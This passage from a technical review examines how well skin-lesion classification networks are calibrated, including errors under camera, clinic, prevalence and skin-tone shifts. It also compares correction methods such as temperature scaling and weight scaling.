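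Underconfidence also occurs with other kinds of medical image. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports it in two networks that classify brain scans, with ECEs of about 0.07 and an average temperature of 0.62.

### Melanoma probabilities after correction

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Pathirana and colleagues' network from 0.0518 to 0.0091. A perfectly calibrated network would get roughly 0.01 by chance on this many images, so the confidence diagram has little room to improve. However, the researchers mention validation images but don't describe a validation set separate from the test set. If they fitted the temperature on the test images, the corrected ECE is too low.

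The results for each diagnosis are less reassuring. In the table, precision is the share of the network's predictions of a diagnosis that were correct, and recall is the share of lesions with that diagnosis that it classified correctly. All figures are for the corrected network.

| Diagnosis | Test images | Average confidence | Precision | Recall | Class-wise ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naevus | 1,363 | 0.932 | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.057 |
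| Melanoma | 222 | 0.838 | 0.722 | 0.901 | 0.044 |
| Benign keratosis | 205 | 0.920 | 0.885 | 0.941 | 0.014 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 100 | 0.959 | 0.913 | 0.950 | 0.004 |
| Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease | 68 | 0.953 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.005 |
| Vascular lesion | 34 | 0.945 | 0.970 | 0.941 | 0.002 |
| Dermatofibroma | 22 | 0.929 | 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.002 |

The paper doesn't specify which images its average confidence for each class covers. If it covers the images that the network assigned to that class, it should be compared with precision, which suggests that "melanoma" answers were overconfident by nearly 12 points and "naevus" answers underconfident by about 4. If it covers the images that really showed that class, it should be compared with recall, and the network was underconfident on melanoma images, with a confidence of 0.838 and an accuracy of 0.901.

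The overall ECE doesn't show which reading is right, because under both the average confidence is within 0.01 of the overall accuracy. The paper's average cross-entropy loss for each class is a better clue, and for dermatofibroma it is 0.735. The network gave this diagnosis 21 times and was wrong once. It must have given the true diagnosis of the misclassified image a probability of about one in a million for the average loss over those 21 images to be that high, even after the correction had made its probabilities less extreme.

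If the loss is averaged over the 22 actual dermatofibromas, two of which the network missed, each miss requires a probability of only about 1 in 1,600. The losses therefore seem to be grouped by true diagnosis. The confidences may be too, so the 12-point gap is not reliable evidence that the "melanoma" answers were overconfident.

The class-wise ECEs are better evidence because they compare the predicted probability of each disease with how often it occurred. Multiplying melanoma's ECE of 0.044 by the 2,014 images gives about 89 lesions, in a test set with only 222 melanomas. The error in the confidence diagram amounts to about 18 lesions.

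A class-wise ECE doesn't show whether the probabilities for a class are too high or too low. But the seven probabilities for an image add up to 1, so if the naevus probabilities are too low on average, the others must be too high by the same total. The errors for melanoma and benign keratosis add up to 0.058, almost the same as the naevus error of 0.057, which would fit naevus probabilities that are too low and probabilities for the other two that are too high. The network also classified 277 images as melanoma, although there were only 222 melanomas, and its training used both resampling and class weights, which push melanoma probabilities up.

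The most likely explanation is that the corrected network still overstated the risk of melanoma, by about 4 percentage points per lesion on average. That would put the expected number of melanomas at about 311 instead of 222. Errors on different diagnoses could cancel out in the confidence diagram, leaving it close to the diagonal.

### Earlier studies

An older study of HAM10000, *Confidence Aware Neural Networks for Skin Cancer Detection* (Khaledyan, Tajally and colleagues, 2021), also found overconfidence. It grouped the diagnoses into cancer and non-cancer and kept 20% of the images, about 2,000, for testing. It doesn't mention keeping images of the same lesion together when splitting the data.

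Khaledyan and colleagues tried three methods that average many predictions for each image. One repeatedly switched off random parts of a single network, another used 30 different networks, and the last combined both. Reliability diagrams showed overconfidence with all three methods. The combination had the lowest ECE, 4.70%. An ordinary network without averaging classified 83.6% of the images correctly, but they gave no ECE for it. Averaging usually lowers confidence, so the ordinary network may well have been more overconfident.

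Averaging also complicated a 2021 study led from the University of Modena. *A Deep Analysis on High Resolution Dermoscopic Image Classification*, by Pollastri, Parreño and colleagues, split the 25,331 images of ISIC 2019, which cover eight diagnoses, into 19,331 for training, 1,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. Each set had the same mix of diagnoses.

Researchers combined three networks by averaging their probabilities over randomly altered copies of each test image. The combination recognised an average of 88.8% of the lesions in each class, compared with 86.1% to 86.7% for the single networks. Temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error of a single network, but applying it to the networks before averaging worsened the combination's calibration.

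Pollastri and colleagues give no ECE figures for this result and don't say whether the combination was overconfident or underconfident. One plausible explanation is that averaging had already removed most of the overconfidence, so softening the probabilities as well made the combination underconfident. Researchers therefore need to check the calibration of the combined probabilities, even if they have checked each network.

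### Why the figures are hard to compare

The table lists the ECEs before correction. It includes GLHF-Net, the network by Wang and colleagues whose calibration curve and ECE seemed to disagree. *Impact of Data Augmentation on Confidence Calibration in Melanoma Classification* (May, Caton and Dondio, 2026) used the ISIC 2020 collection, in which each image is labelled as melanoma or not.

| Study | Collection | Classes | Test images | ECE before correction | Direction |
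|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaledyan and colleagues | HAM10000 | 2 | About 2,000 | 0.047 (lowest of three) | Overconfident |
| Pathirana and colleagues | HAM10000 | 7 | 2,014 | 0.052 | Overconfident |
| Pınar and colleagues | HAM10000 | 7 | About 2,000 per fold | 0.041–0.077 | Underconfident |
| Wang and colleagues | HAM10000 | 2 | About 1,500 | 0.152 | Probably overstated malignancy |
| May and colleagues | ISIC 2020 | 2 | About 3,300 | 0.021–0.050 | Not reported |

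Pınar and colleagues put the ECE of most published systems at 0.10 to 0.13. In the table, only GLHF-Net has an ECE that high, but the table covers few studies, and researchers who measure calibration may also take more care to calibrate their models.

The lowest ECE in the table, 0.0207, is less impressive than it looks, because a program that called every lesion benign with 100% confidence would have an ECE of about 0.018. May and colleagues got the 0.0207 with EfficientNet-B2, the better of the two networks. They divided 33,126 images into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Only about one image in 56 showed a melanoma, and the program would be wrong only on those images.

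That network was still far more useful than the constant answer, because its AUROC was 0.88. The smaller EfficientNet-B0 ranked lesions almost as well but had an ECE of 0.0500. May and colleagues also tested four ways of altering the training images, which lowered the ECEs to between 0.017 and 0.026. For EfficientNet-B2, the largest improvement was 0.0039. That is equivalent to about 13 test images, and the test set had only about 59 melanomas, so the difference could be due to chance.

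The measured gap also depends on how researchers combine results from different folds. For ConvNeXt-T, Pınar and colleagues report a corrected ECE of 0.0274 when they average the five folds' ECEs, but 0.0165 when they pool all the predictions first. Pooling can lower the ECE because chance adds less to it with 10,015 images than with 2,000, and because opposite errors in different folds can cancel. Before correction, the two figures were much closer, at 0.0774 and 0.0741, because the real error was large compared with the error due to chance.

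Studies also use different bins. Hekler et al. used 15 bins with equal numbers of images, while Pathirana et al. and Pınar et al. used 15 bins of equal width. May et al. and Khaledyan et al. don't state how many bins they used.

The same predictions can have very different ECEs if the labels change. The studies in the table compared the networks' answers with the recorded diagnoses. Tao and colleagues used the votes of simulated dermatologists instead, averaged over 100 random draws, so their ECEs for ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST can't be compared with those in the table.

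## What happens with new cameras, clinics and diseases

The studies in the previous section mostly tested networks on images from the same collection as the training data. A clinic that starts using such a network will have its own cameras, patients and diseases. Researchers call a difference between the training images and the images the network is used on a distribution shift, and four kinds matter for skin lesions. The photographs may come from another device or a less careful photographer. Some lesions may have diagnoses that the training data lacked. The patients may differ in age, sex or skin tone. The same diagnoses may also occur in different proportions.

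New cameras, clinics and diseases move the points on a reliability diagram in different ways. Poor photographs tend to lower accuracy more than confidence, so the points sink below the diagonal. The network misclassifies every lesion whose diagnosis was missing from its training data, which lowers accuracy in the bins where those lesions fall. If the network is overconfident for one patient group and underconfident for another, the errors can cancel out in a diagram that combines the groups. A fall in the prevalence of melanoma pushes the whole melanoma curve below the diagonal, even if the camera and the network stay the same.

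### Photographs sent for remote diagnosis

In an early demonstration, *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained models to tell melanomas from naevi and corrected the models' confidence by temperature scaling on validation images. The model they describe in most detail averaged the predictions of five networks and did about as well as dermatologists. They then tested it on several other collections, including one of 101 lesions from patients whom doctors at the San Francisco veterans' hospital had referred for remote diagnosis by photograph.

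On these photographs, Young and colleagues expected an accuracy of 90.7% and observed 77.2%. With 101 lesions, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 68% to 84%. That whole range is below 90.7%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

The expected figure was the model's accuracy on the validation images, not its average confidence on the new ones, so the gap of 13 percentage points is not quite the same as a gap on a reliability diagram. But calibration error, which was measured separately, was also higher on every test collection than on the validation images, for every model. This happened even when the validation and test images came from the same clinic, so some of the increase was probably not caused by a new setting.

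The hospital had photographed 79 of the lesions more than once during the same visit, from different angles or distances. For 24 of them (30%), the predicted probability of melanoma was above the decision threshold of 20.9% in at least one photograph and below it in at least one other. Rotating or flipping a photograph, or changing its brightness or contrast, had a similar effect on 16 of the 101 lesions, although the training had included such alterations. Most of these changes in probability were small, with a median of 1.4 percentage points across three collections, but a small change can alter the classification when the probability is close to the threshold.

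A reliability diagram can't show whether a network gives different probabilities for two photographs of the same mole. If one photograph gets a melanoma probability of 15% and the next gets 30%, the predictions go into different bins, and both bins can be on the diagonal even though the doctor has two different risk estimates for one mole.

### From dermatoscopes to smartphones

Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues tested a larger change of camera in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (2026). They took 11,259 images from HAM10000 and Derm7pt, a smaller teaching collection, and used 60% of them, along with basic patient details, to train a network to recognise naevus, melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and benign keratosis. They tested it on another 10% of these images and on 1,376 smartphone photographs from PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian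 collection. They fitted every correction and threshold on the original collections only, and repeated the experiment five times. The table shows the averages.

| Measure | Original collections | Smartphone photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.3% | 66.0% |
| AUROC, averaged over the four diagnoses | 0.926 | 0.880 |
| ECE before scaling | 6.1% | 21.1% |
| ECE after scaling | 3.4% | 11.6% |
| AUROC of confidence for telling right answers from wrong | 0.818 | 0.695 |
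| Cases kept for the network to answer | 32.4% | 11.5% |
| Accuracy on the cases kept | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The AUROC fell by only 0.046, so the network still ranked lesions fairly well for each diagnosis. Its probabilities deteriorated much more than its ranking, so a study that reported only the AUROC would have missed most of the decline.

The network's cross-entropy loss shows the direction of the error, which the ECE doesn't. On the smartphone photographs, the loss averaged 1.49 before scaling. Giving each of the four diagnoses a probability of 25% for every image would have produced a loss of 1.39. The network's loss was higher even though it was right two thirds of the time, so it must often have given the correct diagnosis a very low probability. Making its probabilities less extreme would have lowered the loss, which means it was overconfident. If it was overconfident in every bin,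 its average confidence was about 87%.

Scaling nearly halved the ECE on the smartphone photographs, but the probabilities as a whole were little better, with the Brier score falling only from 0.546 to 0.542. Shakir and colleagues used a separate temperature for each diagnosis, which can change how the network ranks lesions, and the AUROC fell slightly to 0.870.

They also let the network answer only when its confidence and other measures of doubt were favourable in combination. It answered for about 158 of the 1,376 photographs and got roughly 11 of those wrong. A simpler rule used only a confidence threshold. On the original collections, 1.9% of the answers above it were wrong. On the smartphone photographs, only 7.4% of answers passed the same threshold, and 14.3% of those were wrong. The network's confidence fell on the unfamiliar photographs, but not enough to keep the threshold safe.

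Shakir and colleagues warn against attributing all of this to the camera, because the diagnoses also occurred in very different proportions. Naevi made up 70% of the training collections and 18% of the smartphone photographs, while basal cell carcinoma rose from 5% to 61%. The fifth column of the next table shows the estimated precision for each diagnosis (the share of the network's answers giving that diagnosis that were right) if prevalence had changed but sensitivity and specificity had not.

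| Diagnosis | Original share | Smartphone share | Original precision | Precision expected from prevalence alone | Actual smartphone precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naevus | 69.8% | 17.7% | 93% | 53% | 51% |
| Melanoma | 14.4% | 3.8% | 52% | 21% | 21% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5.3% | 61.4% | 74% | 99% | 96% |
| Benign keratosis | 10.6% | 17.1% | 72% | 81% | 46% |

Prevalence could explain nearly all of the fall in precision for "naevus" answers. The exact match for melanoma is partly luck, because the network recognised fewer melanomas (41% instead of 67%) but also gave fewer false positives. Benign keratosis shows a clear loss that prevalence can't explain, although its definition was broader in HAM10000 than in the Brazilian collection. These estimates are rough, since specificity also depends on which other diseases are present.

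To separate the two effects, Shakir and colleagues repeatedly drew equal numbers of each diagnosis from both test sets and compared the macro-F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and gives every diagnosis equal weight. The gap between the test sets shrank from 19.4 to 14.8 points, so prevalence explained about a quarter of it. The rest can't be attributed to the smartphones alone, because the patients and clinics changed too. Shakir and colleagues did not report the ECE for the balanced sets, so the share of the calibration error due to prevalence is unknown.

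### A new clinic with little loss of calibration

A move to another clinic doesn't always cause severe overconfidence. Pınar and colleagues tested their six HAM10000 networks on 15,172 dermatoscopic images from BCN20000, a collection from a hospital in Barcelona. Balanced accuracy, the average share of each class recognised correctly, fell by 25 points. But with the temperatures fitted on HAM10000, the ECEs were 0.029 to 0.058, only a little above the 0.027 to 0.038 on the original collection.

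The networks' confidence must have fallen almost as far as their accuracy. ConvNeXt-T, for example, was right 77.0% of the time on HAM10000 and 55.0% in Barcelona. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so its average confidence was at least 74% on HAM10000 and at most 61% in Barcelona.

These networks might have stayed better calibrated than the one Shakir and colleagues tested because both image collections came from dermatoscopes, the mix of diagnoses changed less, and Pınar and colleagues had trained with methods that limit confidence. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Pınar and colleagues' result does show that a network can lose a lot of accuracy while its reliability diagram barely changes. Such a network is less useful, but doctors can still use its confidence to judge when it is likely to be wrong.

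Adjusting the temperature on 961 Barcelona images lowered the ECE for two of the networks and raised it slightly for the other four, probably because there was little error left that a single temperature could remove.

### Diagnoses missing from the training data

A softmax output has no place for "none of these". Its probabilities always add up to one over the diagnoses it was trained on, so a lesion with any other diagnosis gets a wrong answer. If a share u of the lesions in a bin have unfamiliar diagnoses, and the network is right on a share a of the others, then

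accuracy of the bin = (1 − u) × a.

Suppose a bin has a confidence and accuracy of 0.90. If one in five of its lesions is now a disease missing from the training data, which the network cannot name, the bin's accuracy drops to 0.72 while its confidence stays at 0.90. If the network gave these unfamiliar lesions low confidence, most of the added errors would be at the left of the diagram, where doctors are already wary of its predictions.

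Young and colleagues tested a melanoma-or-naevus model on 132 actinic keratoses and 1,518 seborrhoeic keratoses, two lesion types absent from its training data. The model was less confident on these than on naevi, but about as confident as on melanomas. They also trained models with a loss that lets a network decline to answer, and these models declined the keratoses no more often than melanomas.

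The harm from a wrong answer depends on the lesion. A seborrhoeic keratosis is harmless, so classifying it as a naevus does little damage, while classifying it as melanoma may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. The error is serious when the network confidently classifies a type of cancer missing from its training data as benign.

Shakir and colleagues tested whether three scores could distinguish familiar lesions from diagnoses outside the four their network was trained to classify. For the unfamiliar diagnoses, they used 362 photographs from Diverse Dermatology Images, a Stanford collection. The network's confidence had an AUROC of 0.502, no better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.515 for a measure of how widely the network spread its probabilities and 0.599 for a score based on the size of its logits. A threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar diagnoses would also have flagged about 97% of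 the familiar ones. The Stanford photographs also came from different cameras, which should have made them easier to tell apart. The test used only one of the five trained networks, so another might do somewhat better.

Unfamiliar diagnoses can be common. In the Brazilian collection, 922 of the 2,298 images showed actinic keratosis or squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Shakir and colleagues left these out because their network had no output for either diagnosis. If it had classified the whole collection, its accuracy would have been about 40% instead of 66%. HAM10000 has a class for actinic keratosis but none for invasive squamous cell carcinoma, so a network trained on all seven of its classes would still have no correct output for some of these patients.

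### Correcting for prevalence

A change in prevalence is the easiest of the four to correct, because its effect follows from Bayes' rule:

P(melanoma | image) = P(image | melanoma) × P(melanoma) / P(image).

Here P(melanoma) is the prevalence, and P(image | melanoma) is how often a melanoma looks like this image. Writing the same rule for "not melanoma" and dividing one equation by the other removes P(image):

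odds of melanoma given the image = [P(image | melanoma) / P(image | not melanoma)] × [P(melanoma) / P(not melanoma)].

Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1. The first bracket describes how lesions look, and the second depends only on prevalence. If lesions of each kind look the same in both places, the first bracket doesn't change, and

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds).

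Suppose a network learned from HAM10000, where 11.1% of the images show melanoma, and a clinic with a prevalence of 1% uses it. The prevalence odds are 0.111 / 0.889 = 0.125 in the collection and 0.01 / 0.99 = 0.0101 in the clinic, so the clinic's odds are 0.081 times the collection's. A lesion with a stated melanoma probability of 50% has odds of 1. Multiplying these by 0.081 gives corrected odds of 0.081, which is a probability of 0.081 / 1.081, or about 7.5%.

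| Stated melanoma probability (11.1% prevalence) | Corrected for 1% prevalence | Corrected for 15% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | 7% |
| 20% | 2% | 26% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 59% |
| 80% | 24% | 85% |
| 95% | 61% | 96% |

The 15% column corresponds to the Queensland part of HAM10000. Without the correction, the melanoma curve in the 1% clinic would lie far below the diagonal. The confidence diagram could show the opposite, as with class weights, because most lesions there are benign and the model would be underconfident in its "not melanoma" answers.

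With more than two diagnoses, the correction multiplies each probability by that diagnosis's new prevalence divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to one. The formula for class weights has the same form, and a drop in melanoma prevalence from 11.1% to 1% distorts the probabilities as much as giving melanoma about 12 times the weight of everything else. If researchers used class weights or resampling in training, the correction must undo those too. A network trained with full inverse-frequency weights behaves as if every diagnosis had been equally common, so the correction should use one in seven as melanoma's old prevalence.

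Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, isolated the effect in 30 medical tasks, including X-rays, brain scans and endoscopy but no skin lesions. They kept the networks fixed and resampled the test images until the most common class outnumbered the rarest by up to ten to one. Calibration error generally grew as the classes became less balanced than they were in development. Temperature scaling did not correct this. When the choice is between two diagnoses, no temperature can change a probability of 50%, but in the example above the correct value is 7.5%. Adding a separate adjustment for each class, based on the expected prevalences, kept the error close to zero across the whole range, even when those prevalences were slightly wrong.

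The correction requires a network that is already calibrated. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also implies this order, noting that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating to bring their outputs closer to the real probabilities. Suppose a network assigns a 90% probability of melanoma to a group of lesions in the original collection, but only 70% of them are melanomas. Correcting the 90% for a prevalence of 1% gives 42%, while correcting the true 70% gives 16%.

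The formula also requires images within each class to look the same in both places, which is a harder condition to meet. Many patients see a specialist because a mole looks suspicious, so a specialist collection probably has a larger share of odd-looking naevi than a general practice. If naevi resembling a particular melanoma were half as common among naevi in general practice as among those in the specialist collection, the first bracket would double and the corrected probability would be 14%, not 7.5%. The melanomas may also look different, perhaps because patients come earlier. A new camera can change how every class looks. The formula removes only the error due to prevalence, so a test on local patients is needed to measure the remaining error.

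### Age and sex

The same reasoning applies to groups of patients within one clinic. The ISIC 2020 test set has 10,982 images, and melanoma makes up 1.3% of those from patients under 50 and 3.4% of those from older patients. Suppose a network ignores age and is calibrated on the whole set, and that melanomas and other lesions look the same at every age. Among lesions given a 30% probability of melanoma, about 18% of those from younger patients and 38% of those from older patients would be melanomas, but a reliability diagram for the whole set would show neither error.

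Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, looked for such errors in the model that won the ISIC 2020 competition, which combines 90 networks. Their method searches for any group of patients whose risk the model overestimates or underestimates, then measures which patient details matter most to the finding. It detected errors in both directions. Apart from the predicted risk itself, age mattered most for both.

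Results were similar on 603 images from a New York cancer centre, where the model's AUROC was 0.850 instead of 0.949. On the competition images, the evidence that the model overstated risk was much stronger than the evidence that it understated risk, while in New York the two were about equal. Melanoma prevalence was 2.4% in the competition set and 15.8% in New York, and a rise in prevalence would shift the error towards understating risk. The smaller number of images and other differences between the collections may also have contributed.

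Only four of the 18 network designs in the winning model used patient details. When Dominique and colleagues tested one such network on the competition images, age was no longer a leading factor in overstated risk, though it remained one in understated risk. Giving a network the patient's age may therefore remove some of the error. Their test counted any deviation from perfect calibration, however small, and did not estimate how far off the risk was for each age group.

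Shakir and colleagues did measure the size of the error by age, using the smartphone photographs.

| Age | Images | Accuracy | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 209 | 78.2% | 6.7% |
| 40–59 | 467 | 54.2% | 18.8% |
| 60 and over | 700 | 64.7% | 9.9% |

The mix of diagnoses probably explains much of the youngest group's result. Naevi made up 159 of its 209 images, and only two showed melanoma, so its low ECE is almost no evidence about melanoma risk in young patients. The mix explains less of the difference between the older groups, since basal cell carcinoma made up about two thirds of the images in both. The three groups differed statistically significantly overall, but with only five trained networks, the researchers did not consider any comparison between two groups conclusive. The ECEs for women and men were 12.7% and 14.5%, too close to establish a difference.

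### Skin tone

There is very little evidence on how well these networks are calibrated on dark skin. Studies usually describe skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). Dominique and colleagues did not find skin type to be an important source of miscalibration in New York, but of their 603 images, 581 showed types I to III, 22 showed type IV, and none showed types V or VI. Most patients in Young and colleagues' study were older and white, and Pınar and colleagues could not analyse skin type because their collections did not record it in a usable form.

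Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, made one of the few direct comparisons of calibration on light and dark skin. They used the Brazilian smartphone collection, in which 1,494 images have a Fitzpatrick type recorded by specialists during the patient's appointment. (Shakir and colleagues used images from the same collection, but report that they had no usable skin-tone data.) Light-skinned cases outnumbered dark-skinned ones by about 20 to 1. By several measures, including the ECE, a network for detecting malignant lesions at first appeared worse calibrated on dark skin. The difference disappeared when the researchers reduced the light-skinned group to the size of the dark-skinned one.

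The apparent gap was therefore largely an effect of small samples, which inflate the ECE. But the equal-sized comparison doesn't show that calibration was equally good, because each test set would have had only about 14 images of dark skin. Even if all of them fell into one bin with a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy would have a standard error of 11 percentage points, so a large real difference could go unnoticed.

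*Beyond Confidence* (2023) compared ECE across skin types for a nine-class network on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of clinical photographs. The results improved in every group after recalibration that took account of how unusual each image was, without using the skin-type labels. This is encouraging, but the photographs were not dermatoscopic. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) used dermatoscopic images from HAM10000, but compared classification errors, not calibration. Dividing the images into six skin-colour groups instead of three increased the largest gap in F1 score between groups by 33 to 42 points, partly because a few mistakes can change the score of a very small group.

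Researchers also have few images for testing how networks handle unfamiliar diagnoses on dark skin. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021), using a varied group of networks improved detection of conditions missing from the training data for every range of skin types. The improvement was largest for types V and VI, at 17 points of AUROC, but the paper cautions that there were too few images of these skin types for a confident conclusion.

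A network trained mainly on light skin could overstate or understate the risk of skin cancer in people with dark skin. Skin cancer is less common in them, so the network would overstate their risk if lesions looked the same in both groups, as the prevalence formula assumes. But skin colour itself changes the image, and doctors tend to find skin cancer later in people with dark skin, so the cancers may look different too. Existing collections are too small to show which way the error goes. A precise melanoma curve for skin types V and VI would need about 200 melanomas, the suggested minimum, and the New York collection has three from type IV skin and none from types V or VI.

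## Methods that bring confidence closer to accuracy

Researchers can correct much of a network's overconfidence without collecting more training images or building a better network. The simplest methods adjust a trained network's probabilities without changing the network itself. Other methods change the training or average several predictions for each image. These require more computation, and some can make the network underconfident.

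### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. In the earlier example, logits of 6 for naevus, 2 for melanoma and 0 for benign keratosis give a confidence of 0.98 in naevus. At T = 2 the logits become 3, 1 and 0, and the confidence falls to 0.84. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number can't change which is largest, so the diagnosis is still naevus and the network's accuracy stays the same.

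*Improved Trainable Calibration Method for Neural Networks on Medical Imaging Classification* (2020) describes how researchers train the network as usual, freeze its weights, and then fit the temperature on held-out images with known diagnoses. They usually choose the temperature that gives the lowest average cross-entropy. Suppose 100 held-out lesions all get the logits 6, 2 and 0, and 84 are naevi and 16 are melanomas.

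| Temperature | Confidence in naevus | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

The loss is lowest at a temperature of about 1.9, where the confidence of 0.86 is close to the accuracy of 84%. The temperature must be fitted on images that are new to the network, because the network may classify nearly all of its training images correctly. A confidence of 0.98 would look justified on those images, and the fitted temperature would be too low.

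Researchers can also fit the temperature to a measure of calibration instead of cross-entropy. In *Calibration of Medical Imaging Classification Systems with Weight Scaling* (2022), Frenkel and Goldberger chose the temperature with the lowest ECE on their validation images, citing earlier evidence that this works better. The same year, Carse and colleagues tried several calibration measures on skin images and microscope images of tissue, and found little or no advantage over cross-entropy. Their comparison, cited in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), also covered two changes to training, focal loss and label smoothing.

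### Errors that one temperature can't repair

A single temperature can't correct overconfidence in one class and underconfidence in another. In an earlier example, a network gave 1,000 images a confidence of 0.90 and was right on 72% of its melanoma diagnoses, 92% of its naevus diagnoses and 90% overall. If melanoma and naevus were the only classes, the fitted temperature would be 1, which leaves the confidences unchanged. A higher temperature would bring confidence closer to accuracy for the melanoma diagnoses but make the naevus diagnoses more underconfident.

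With more than two classes, temperature scaling can also change which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose a network gives one lesion a 55% chance of being a naevus and splits the rest equally among six other diagnoses. It gives another lesion a 53% chance of being a naevus and a 47% chance of being a melanoma. At T = 2, confidence falls to 31% for the first lesion but only to 52% for the second, because scaling raises the probabilities of all six alternatives for the first lesion. Frenkel and Goldberger found that temperature scaling reversed the order of 3% of image pairs in their HAM10000 test set.

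Shakir and colleagues used a separate temperature for each class, which makes the correction more flexible. *DATS* (2025) fits such temperatures by minimising the Brier score, for networks that learn new classes over time. But separate temperatures can change the diagnosis. If the logits are 6 for naevus and 5 for melanoma, and the temperatures are 3 and 2, the scaled logits are 2 and 2.5, so the diagnosis changes from naevus to melanoma.

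Vector scaling multiplies each logit by a separate factor and adds an offset, which requires 14 parameters for seven classes. Matrix scaling lets each new logit depend on all the old ones and requires 56 parameters. The offsets can undo the effect of class weighting, which a single temperature can't do.

Frenkel and Goldberger proposed weight scaling, which mixes the network's probabilities with an equal chance for every class:

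new pₖ = α pₖ + (1 − α) / 7

They sort the held-out images into bins by confidence and calculate α for each bin:

α = (accuracy − 1/7) / (confidence − 1/7)

In the five-bin example from the section on reliability diagrams, the last bin had a mean confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.91. Its α is 0.92, which brings the mean confidence down to 0.91. The diagnosis never changes, but the mixing gives every disease in that bin a probability of at least 1.2%, even melanoma when the lesion is almost certainly not melanoma. The method also caps α at 1, so it can't correct underconfidence.

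They fitted each correction on 1,001 HAM10000 images and tested it on another 1,001. The table shows the ECEs.

| Network | Before correction | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling | Weight scaling by bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.17% | 1.76% | 5.28% | 3.08% | 1.58% |
| DenseNet-121 | 4.91% | 2.36% | 7.59% | 3.30% | 1.71% |
| VGG-16 | 7.73% | 2.94% | 3.57% | 1.78% | 1.59% |

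Scaling with a single temperature removed between half and two thirds of the calibration error. Vector scaling made two of the three networks worse, perhaps because it had too few images of the rare diseases. A random set of 1,001 HAM10000 images has only about a dozen dermatofibromas. Weight scaling had the lowest ECEs, but even a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of roughly 1.5% by chance on this many images, so its small advantage for ResNet-50 is little evidence that it works better. The paper doesn't mention keeping photographs of the same lesion in the same data split, so all these errors may be larger on new lesions.

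Isotonic regression can also correct confidence. Researchers use held-out images to fit a curve from confidence to accuracy that never goes down, then replace each new confidence with the matching accuracy on the curve. This can help when a network is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. *Beyond Overconfidence* compared isotonic regression with temperature scaling, smooth spline curves and a method that mixes scaled, unscaled and equal probabilities. Isotonic regression and splines worked best on ImageNet, but temperature scaling and the mixture were the most reliable on HAM10000 and three other medical collections. One likely reason is that flexible curves need more held-out images than researchers can set aside from most medical collections.

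### Fitting the temperature to the decision

A clinic doesn't need every probability to be equally accurate. The threshold for investigating a possible cancer is usually below 50%, so a lesion with a 60% chance of being malignant gets the same response as one with a 90% chance. McKenna and Carse (2024), in *Calibrating Where It Matters*, therefore fitted the temperature only on images with a malignancy probability below 0.5. The same images fall below 0.5 at any temperature.

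The images covered seven diagnoses from ISIC 2019, with 60% used for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The table shows the expected calibration errors (ECEs) for lesions above and below 0.5.

| Network | Malignancy probability | Before correction | Ordinary scaling | Constrained scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 | Below 0.5 | 2.64% | 0.80% | 0.58% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 0.5 or above | 5.25% | 1.35% | 2.87% |
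| ResNet101 | Below 0.5 | 2.95% | 1.61% | 1.51% |
| ResNet101 | 0.5 or above | 3.83% | 1.56% | 1.67% |

Ordinary scaling brought most of the improvement. For EfficientNet-B7, the constraint lowered the error for predictions below 0.5 by another 0.2 percentage points but doubled the error for those above. A calibrated network would have an ECE of about 1% by chance on the roughly 3,000 test images with predictions below 0.5, so the extra gain is not convincing. The constraint may still help where ordinary scaling leaves a larger error near the threshold. McKenna and Carse suggest giving a number only in the well-calibrated range, and otherwise saying only that the lesion is more likely malignant than benign.

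### Averaging altered copies of an image

Hekler, Brinker and Buettner, in *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration* (2023), combined temperature scaling with test-time augmentation, which gives the network several altered versions of the same image. They made four copies of each image with random changes such as rotation, zooming and brightness adjustment. They averaged the logits from all five versions, then applied a temperature fitted on unaltered images. If small changes to an image change the network's output, averaging tends to lower its confidence. The method requires running the network five times per image instead of once.

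One study trained nine networks to tell melanomas from naevi, using images from Barcelona, Vienna and Queensland, and set aside 1,000 images for fitting corrections and 1,000 for testing. Adding augmentation to temperature scaling raised the average accuracy from 85.1% to 86.9% and improved the Brier score from 0.212 to 0.193. The ECE rose from 2.7% to 3.3%, though it varied by about a percentage point between networks. Averaging may have made some of the networks underconfident, since the temperature had been right for single predictions.

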